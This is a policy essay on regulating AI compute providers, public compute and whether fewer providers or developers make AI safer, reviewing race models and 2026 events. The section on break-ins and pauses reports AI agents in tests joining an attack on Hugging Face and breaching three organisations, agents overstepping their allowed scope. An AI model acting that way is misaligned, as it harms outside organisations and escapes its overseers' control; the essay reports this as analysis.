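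Price regulation is meant to stop a company from selling less so that it can charge more, but AI compute may be scarce for a different reason. Amazon told investors in October 2024 that the main limit was the supply of chips. If so, a low price would only lengthen the queue. If customers were willing to pay $2 an hour per chip and the regulator set the price at $1.29, a developer that got 10,000 chips for a year would gain about $62 million, and it might be able to resell its place.

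A low price could also discourage companies from building clusters. To avoid this, a regulator could exempt each new cluster for its first three years. But if the largest site's capacity kept doubling every seven months, as it has recently, the largest sites would be about 35 times bigger by the time a cluster's exemption ended, and the rule would cover hardly any frontier compute.

Narechania and Sitaraman reply that separation would encourage providers to improve their cloud services, and that fair access would let more companies build on them. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has tried these rules on AI clusters. I would be wary of fixing prices during a shortage. Publishing prices and reserving some capacity for short rentals would be less risky.

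### When a provider has to refuse

A duty to serve everyone would conflict with export controls and customer checks, which require providers to turn some customers away. Utility law allows limited exceptions to such a duty, but it is hard to stop providers from abusing them. AT&T once kept competitors' devices off its telephone network by calling them harmful, and a cloud company could similarly refuse to serve a rival by calling its model unsafe.

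The regulator could guard against this by writing the grounds for refusal itself and making providers apply them to their own laboratories too. A provider that refused a customer would have to give its reasons in writing, and the customer could appeal to the regulator. The regulator would have to decide within days, because a developer can't leave its engineers idle for months.

Penalties would matter as much as the wording of an equal-access rule. If the penalty for wrongly refusing a customer were much smaller than the heavy fines for breaking export rules, providers would turn away anyone who looked doubtful, including small foreign companies with complicated ownership. A provider might be more willing to serve such customers if it could ask officials about them in advance and rely on the answer.

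### Microsoft's voluntary principles

Microsoft announced eleven "AI Access Principles" in February 2024. It promised to expand its computing capacity for other developers' models, including open ones, and to let customers move their data to another cloud. It also promised not to use confidential information from developers on its cloud to compete with them, which would address one of the FTC staff's concerns.

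All eleven principles are subject to Microsoft's legal obligations and to "objective and effective standards" for protecting the public. The company can therefore refuse a dangerous customer, but it writes and applies many of those standards itself.

The principles contain no promise of equal prices and no rule for allocating chips during a shortage. Microsoft could follow all eleven while giving OpenAI a better price and first access to scarce chips. It can also change the principles. Microsoft says it based them partly on lessons from its 2006 Windows Principles, which it published after more than 15 years of controversy and litigation over Windows.

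### Public compute

Narechania and Sitaraman also propose a "public option", a government service that competes with private ones. It could offer developers an alternative to the largest clouds and put some pressure on their prices. Competition can improve the public service too. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a study of Minneapolis, where the city's own rubbish collectors became more efficient after private companies began competing with them.

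Several governments already support public access to compute, or plan to:

- The United States has the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), for researchers.
- California has plans for a public cloud called CalCompute.
- The EU has a programme of "AI factories" and larger "gigafactories".
- Britain has its AI Research Resource.
- India subsidises access to chips.

These programmes differ in whether the government owns the hardware or helps users rent it. In January 2023 the task force that designed NAIRR proposed a mix of computing resources that could include commercial clouds. It wanted at least one large supercomputer for machine learning but didn't settle whether a public body would run it. Narechania and Sitaraman want NAIRR to be a true public service, because paying for researchers to use Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud would strengthen the companies NAIRR is meant to compete with.

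Subsidised rental has another weakness when clusters are full, since it helps some users outbid others without adding chips. A public cluster adds capacity that researchers can count on, but if chipmakers can't increase production, its chips would otherwise have gone to another buyer.

A public cluster would have to be very expensive to match the largest private ones. The 1,037 megawatts at New Carlisle could run about 813,000 H100s, based on Sastry and colleagues' figure for server power. The table shows what different budgets would buy at $31,000 per chip, excluding the cost of buildings and electricity.

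| Spending on chips | H100s | Share of New Carlisle | Time for 10^26 FLOP at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 3,200 | 0.4% | 2.5 years |
| $1 billion | 32,000 | 4% | 90 days |
| $10 billion | 323,000 | 40% | 9 days |
| $25 billion | 813,000 | 100% | 4 days |

These shares probably overstate the public cluster's relative capacity, because newer chips do more work with the same power. The cluster would also fall behind quickly. At the recent rate of growth, if it matched the largest private site when it opened, it would be an eighth the size of the largest private site 21 months later.

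A smaller cluster would still be useful. If 1,000 research groups shared the $1 billion cluster equally, each would have 32 chips, enough to study existing models and train modest ones. Together they would do a lot of research that private companies have little reason to pay for, though they wouldn't create a new competitor to OpenAI.

### Who gets to use it

A government that owns a cluster has to choose its users, so public compute brings back some of the discretion that open access is meant to avoid. Ministers could favour a well-connected national company or a university in a marginal constituency. To limit this, independent reviewers could rank applications, or the government could hold a lottery among those that meet a published standard. Being refused is less serious than losing a licence, because a rejected applicant can still rent compute privately if it has the money. Narechania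 and Sitaraman suggest a research cloud that universities, non-profits and government would own jointly, so that no single minister would control it.

More access also means more people who could misuse powerful AI. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, supported a British AI Research Resource but criticised the government's review for saying little about how to govern its use. They proposed tiers of access, in which anyone who wanted a large amount of public compute would have to show that they would use it responsibly or submit their system to outside scrutiny. Small users would face fewer requirements.

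This would put most of the checks on the few projects large enough to train an advanced model. A group with 32 H100s could perform about 4 × 10^23 operations in a year, roughly a seventh of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. But it could still run or modify a dangerous model that someone else released, so even the lowest tier would need rules on use.

Whittlestone and colleagues also wanted the resource to give academics access to leading companies' finished models over the internet. Researchers could then test a frontier model without the compute to train one, and the developer could keep its safeguards in place. But the researchers would need the cooperation of the companies they were scrutinising, and a company could withdraw access after an embarrassing result. Some of that work could still continue on a public cluster able to run openly released models.

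## Whether fewer compute providers would make AI safer

A small number of providers would be easier to guard. Suppose each data centre that holds a copy of a frontier model has a 1 per cent chance each year of letting thieves copy it. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 4.9 per cent with five such sites and nearly 40 per cent with 50. Inspection would also be easier, since an agency with 50 inspectors could station ten at each of five companies but only one at each of 50. Any agreement to slow AI development would also have fewer parties who might break it.

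The most ambitious argument for having few compute providers is that AI developers with fewer rivals might be more careful. If several developers race to build a very powerful AI, each may neglect safety for fear of coming second.

### A race between two teams or five

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a simple mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first AI.

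- Each team has a fixed capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- "Enmity", e, measures how much the teams mind losing. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

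The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, even its own:

1. All the teams choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n.
2. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ.
3. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever that team wins, which costs it ε/n.
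4. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at s = μ/(e × n), or at complete safety if that number is above 1.

The chance of disaster is 1 − s, so it rises with the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these results:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
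|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The results depend heavily on μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking. When μ is high, skill largely decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Lower enmity (e) also reduces the danger. Extra teams can reduce it too if each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

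However, the teams in the model are developers, and a cap on compute providers would not necessarily change their number, since one provider could rent chips to all five. A cap on licences for large training runs would directly reduce the number of teams, but it might also increase enmity between the remaining teams if a developer that came second risked losing its licence permanently.

### What newer models add

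*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects building AGI to leave it worse off, because a disaster caused by a rival would hurt it anyway.

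But the same model gives a reason to be careful about restricting compute. Below that number of firms, giving each firm more resources lowers the risk, because the firm spends some of them on safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda recommending fewer competitors with more support for each in some circumstances. A government that capped the number of developers and then heavily taxed their compute could undo part of the benefit. The model also suggests that adding a cautious public project as a competitor can make the race safer.

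Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares reducing the number of developers with setting a common limit on the share of compute that each developer spends on making its models more capable. He models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
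|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing one of three labs lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while binding all three to the rule lowers it by 69 points. If one lab adopts the rule alone, its two rivals slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 per cent.

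Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it, so these percentages aren't forecasts. When he starts from 25 per cent instead, the rule reduces the danger to 3.8 per cent, so there is much less to gain. The ranking is more believable than the numbers, since two labs that compete freely still have a reason to hurry.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion using a game between two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. The firms race if the risk of disaster is low and hold back, without any government telling them to, if it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Cutting the industry to two firms therefore doesn't guarantee restraint, particularly if the firms think the danger is small.

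The models seem to disagree about openness. Armstrong and colleagues (2013) find that teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, whereas Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back. The models differ in what a team can do with the information. In the first, each team chooses its safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only gives it a reason to take risks. In the second, a firm can respond when a rival speeds up, but it responds later if the rival's lead is secret. AI companies make these choices repeatedly, so the second model is probably the better guide.

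Competition can also improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models several firms that build on one provider's AI and invest more in safety when they compete over it than when they coordinate. But competition also cuts their profits, which leaves them less to invest. The result seems more relevant to ordinary faults that a customer would notice than to a catastrophe that affects everyone.

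There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Each unsafe move added to the player's own chance of a setback at the end. Contrary to the researchers' main hypothesis, players took about as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 per cent as when it was 60. A later, exploratory analysis found that players took more risks when they were behind and after their opponent had taken risks. Two players were enough to produce risky behaviour, but the experiment didn't test whether five would have been worse.

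### The case for many

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, thinks concentration is itself the danger. His essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

He starts from the fact that a general-purpose model, like a computer, can always do harm in the wrong hands. The only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model itself from the public and offer a restricted service such as a chatbot. The staff of a few companies would still have the full model. If AI became as powerful as the supporters of licensing fear, those companies could become more powerful than any state and use the model to build the next one faster than anyone else.

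Everyone left out would then have a strong reason to get a model by stealing one, training one or taking over a company that had one. Howard also worries that companies and politicians would try hard to control the licensing board, because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world.

AI companies know far more about their models than officials do, which makes regulatory capture more likely, and the largest companies may also benefit from strict rules. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a federal law requiring a risk assessment before each new training run, outside audits and independent assessors inside companies. Eleven days before he did so, Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. It can easily pay for these measures, which a new competitor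 might not be able to afford.

That doesn't prove that Amodei wants to keep competitors out. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita points out that a company may sincerely want rules for everyone because it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Both motives lead to the same public statements, so the details of a proposal are more useful evidence. A company that wanted safety rather than protection from competition should accept an exemption for small developers, public funding for their audits, and no cap on the number of licenses.

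Howard also cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on the risks of a market with few developers. If most services run on the same few models, one security flaw affects them all, and a person whom one service wrongly rejects may be rejected by the others too. Those companies would also decide what AI may say to the public and could influence what people believe.

The possibility of shared flaws weakens the case for having fewer sites to guard. The 4.9 per cent figure assumes that thieves have to defeat each site separately. If all five sites use the same software, one flaw might open them all. But fifty small companies might all buy that software too, and have fewer people looking for the flaw.

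Howard instead proposes making models open, so that outside experts can find weaknesses and prepare defences, and regulating how people use them. Gan's model gives this some unexpected support. In it, if every lab published its research findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. He adds that in practice publication would be delayed, labs would keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

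Openness helps defenders most when they can act quickly. A software company can send its customers a fix for a flaw within days. If an open model helped someone make a dangerous virus, the defence might be a vaccine, which takes much longer, and nobody could recall the model in the meantime. Supporters of licensing can also argue that outside researchers don't need a copy of the model to examine it, since a law could give them supervised access.

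### Break-ins and pauses in 2026

Events in 2026 make it hard to defend Howard's argument that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. If Howard counted testing as use, rules on use would have to apply inside the laboratory, long before a product exists.

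Both companies are among the largest users of compute and could have afforded any precautions a licence might have required, yet they failed to contain their agents. But the break-ins don't show that small developers are safer, because small developers may have had no agents capable of such attacks, or may have failed to notice attacks that occurred.

These incidents also do not show that licensing fails, because neither company needed a licence, though both would probably have qualified for one. A data-centre licence aimed mainly at theft would have focused on intruders rather than on agents getting out. An inspector who checked the tests' connections to the internet might have prevented some of the damage, but a government can send inspectors without limiting the number of companies.

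The pauses better support the case for having few providers. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. Fifty companies would be unlikely to do this in a day.

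On 30 November Anthropic went further and postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Amodei wanted stronger safeguards first, and said no safety incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance. Smaller experiments continued and will make up for some of the lost time. A few hours later OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people.

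Endorsing a slower pace is easy, and six weeks is a short time. In Gan's main scenario, the common rule lengthens the takeoff period by 51 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that voluntary safety measures work over the long term. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) list reasons to expect trouble, including competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition. The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September set up safety controls and audits but did not limit the pace.

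These events are limited evidence for or against licensing. The labs could coordinate because there were few of them, and there were few because frontier AI is expensive. A licensing scheme without a cap might not have changed their number much. The labs had no way to make their promises binding, which a law could do by setting the same limits for everyone. A small group of companies can also use its meetings to fix prices, and Gan notes that the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise concerns under competition law. Officials could reduce that risk by attending the meetings and publishing what the companies agree on.

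### The same capability with less compute

All these arguments assume that whoever controls large amounts of compute controls the most dangerous capabilities. This becomes less true as algorithms improve. Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months amounts to a 2.8-fold fall each year. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold fall. At the threefold rate:

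compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ 3^t

If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later. With Epoch AI's figure, it would take about 4.4 × 10^24. The table shows what a 90-day run would require at the threefold rate, assuming 40 per cent utilisation and today's price of about $31,000 per H100.

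| Years from now | Compute for the same capability | H100s for a 90-day run | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 32,200 | $1 billion |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | $332 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | $111 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | $37 million |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 130 | $4 million |

The real cost would probably fall faster, because chips improve too. Howard argued in 2023 that compute limits were already unenforceable, since volunteers could train a model together on gaming computers. Training this way is still difficult for the largest runs, because the machines must constantly exchange data. But he was right that we can't reliably use today's largest runs to predict how much compute a small group will need later.

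Limits on compute could slow this fall, because developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments that use compute, but nobody knows by how much. The estimates are also averages over past models, so a particular dangerous skill could become cheap to develop much sooner or later than the table suggests.

People can also avoid training a model by downloading an open-weight one, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. In mid-2023, by Howard's account, the best open-weight models matched cheaper commercial models but not GPT-4. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi reported that its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on an index of ability from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. A difference in points doesn't translate neatly into months, but if open models reach a given capability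 a year after the leaders, licensing the leaders keeps it out of general circulation for about a year. An American licence could forbid American developers to publish their weights, but Xiaomi wouldn't need one because it is a Chinese company.

A head start of a year or more may still be worth having if the leading developers and the government use it to learn what a model can do and prepare for others to have it. They could, for example, fix the software flaws the model can find.

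### What to do about a fixed threshold

After three years, a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP no longer covers some dangerous models, because new models can match the capability of those it originally covered with a twenty-seventh of the compute. The rule also applies to more companies, because more of them can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP, which now produces a model that would once have taken 2.7 × 10^27.

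Which failure matters more depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger is a specific skill, such as designing a virus, a model with that skill remains dangerous however far the leading models advance, and the threshold should fall. If defenders with the newest models can cope with attackers who use older ones, only the leading developers need close supervision, and the threshold should rise. The FRONTIER Act in the House lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it, which is appropriate only in the second case.

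A falling threshold would eventually cover ordinary computers, a drawback it shares with the limits in Scher and colleagues' agreement. If a threshold of 10^26 FLOP fell by two-thirds each year, then after about seven years 16 H100s could reach it in a 90-day run.

A second option is to test capabilities directly, as Microsoft proposed in 2023. Better algorithms can't get a developer around such a rule, because it applies to what a model can do rather than how much compute was used to train it. But a developer can test a model only once it exists, and the 2026 break-ins happened during testing. An authority also needs a way to decide whom to test, so it would probably keep a compute threshold as a first filter. A low threshold is less of a burden if developers who cross it have to take a test instead of applying for a licence.

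Lawmakers can also base the rules on the company. New York's RAISE Act uses a revenue test, and the FRONTIER Act uses tests of revenue and spending. Such rules can cover everything a large developer does, including experiments and internal use, and they spare universities and small firms. A company's accounts are easier to check than its training runs.

Both laws still apply only to developers with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations, so they keep part of the old problem. Because they also test revenue, a laboratory that had spent $5 billion of its investors' money but sold nothing would not count as a "large" developer under either law. A test based on spending alone would close that gap.

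No size test will catch a small group that repeats a large developer's work three years later with $37 million of chips. A spending limit low enough to include the group would also cover thousands of ordinary businesses. Customer checks at cloud providers might find the group if it rented its chips and the threshold for those checks had also fallen.
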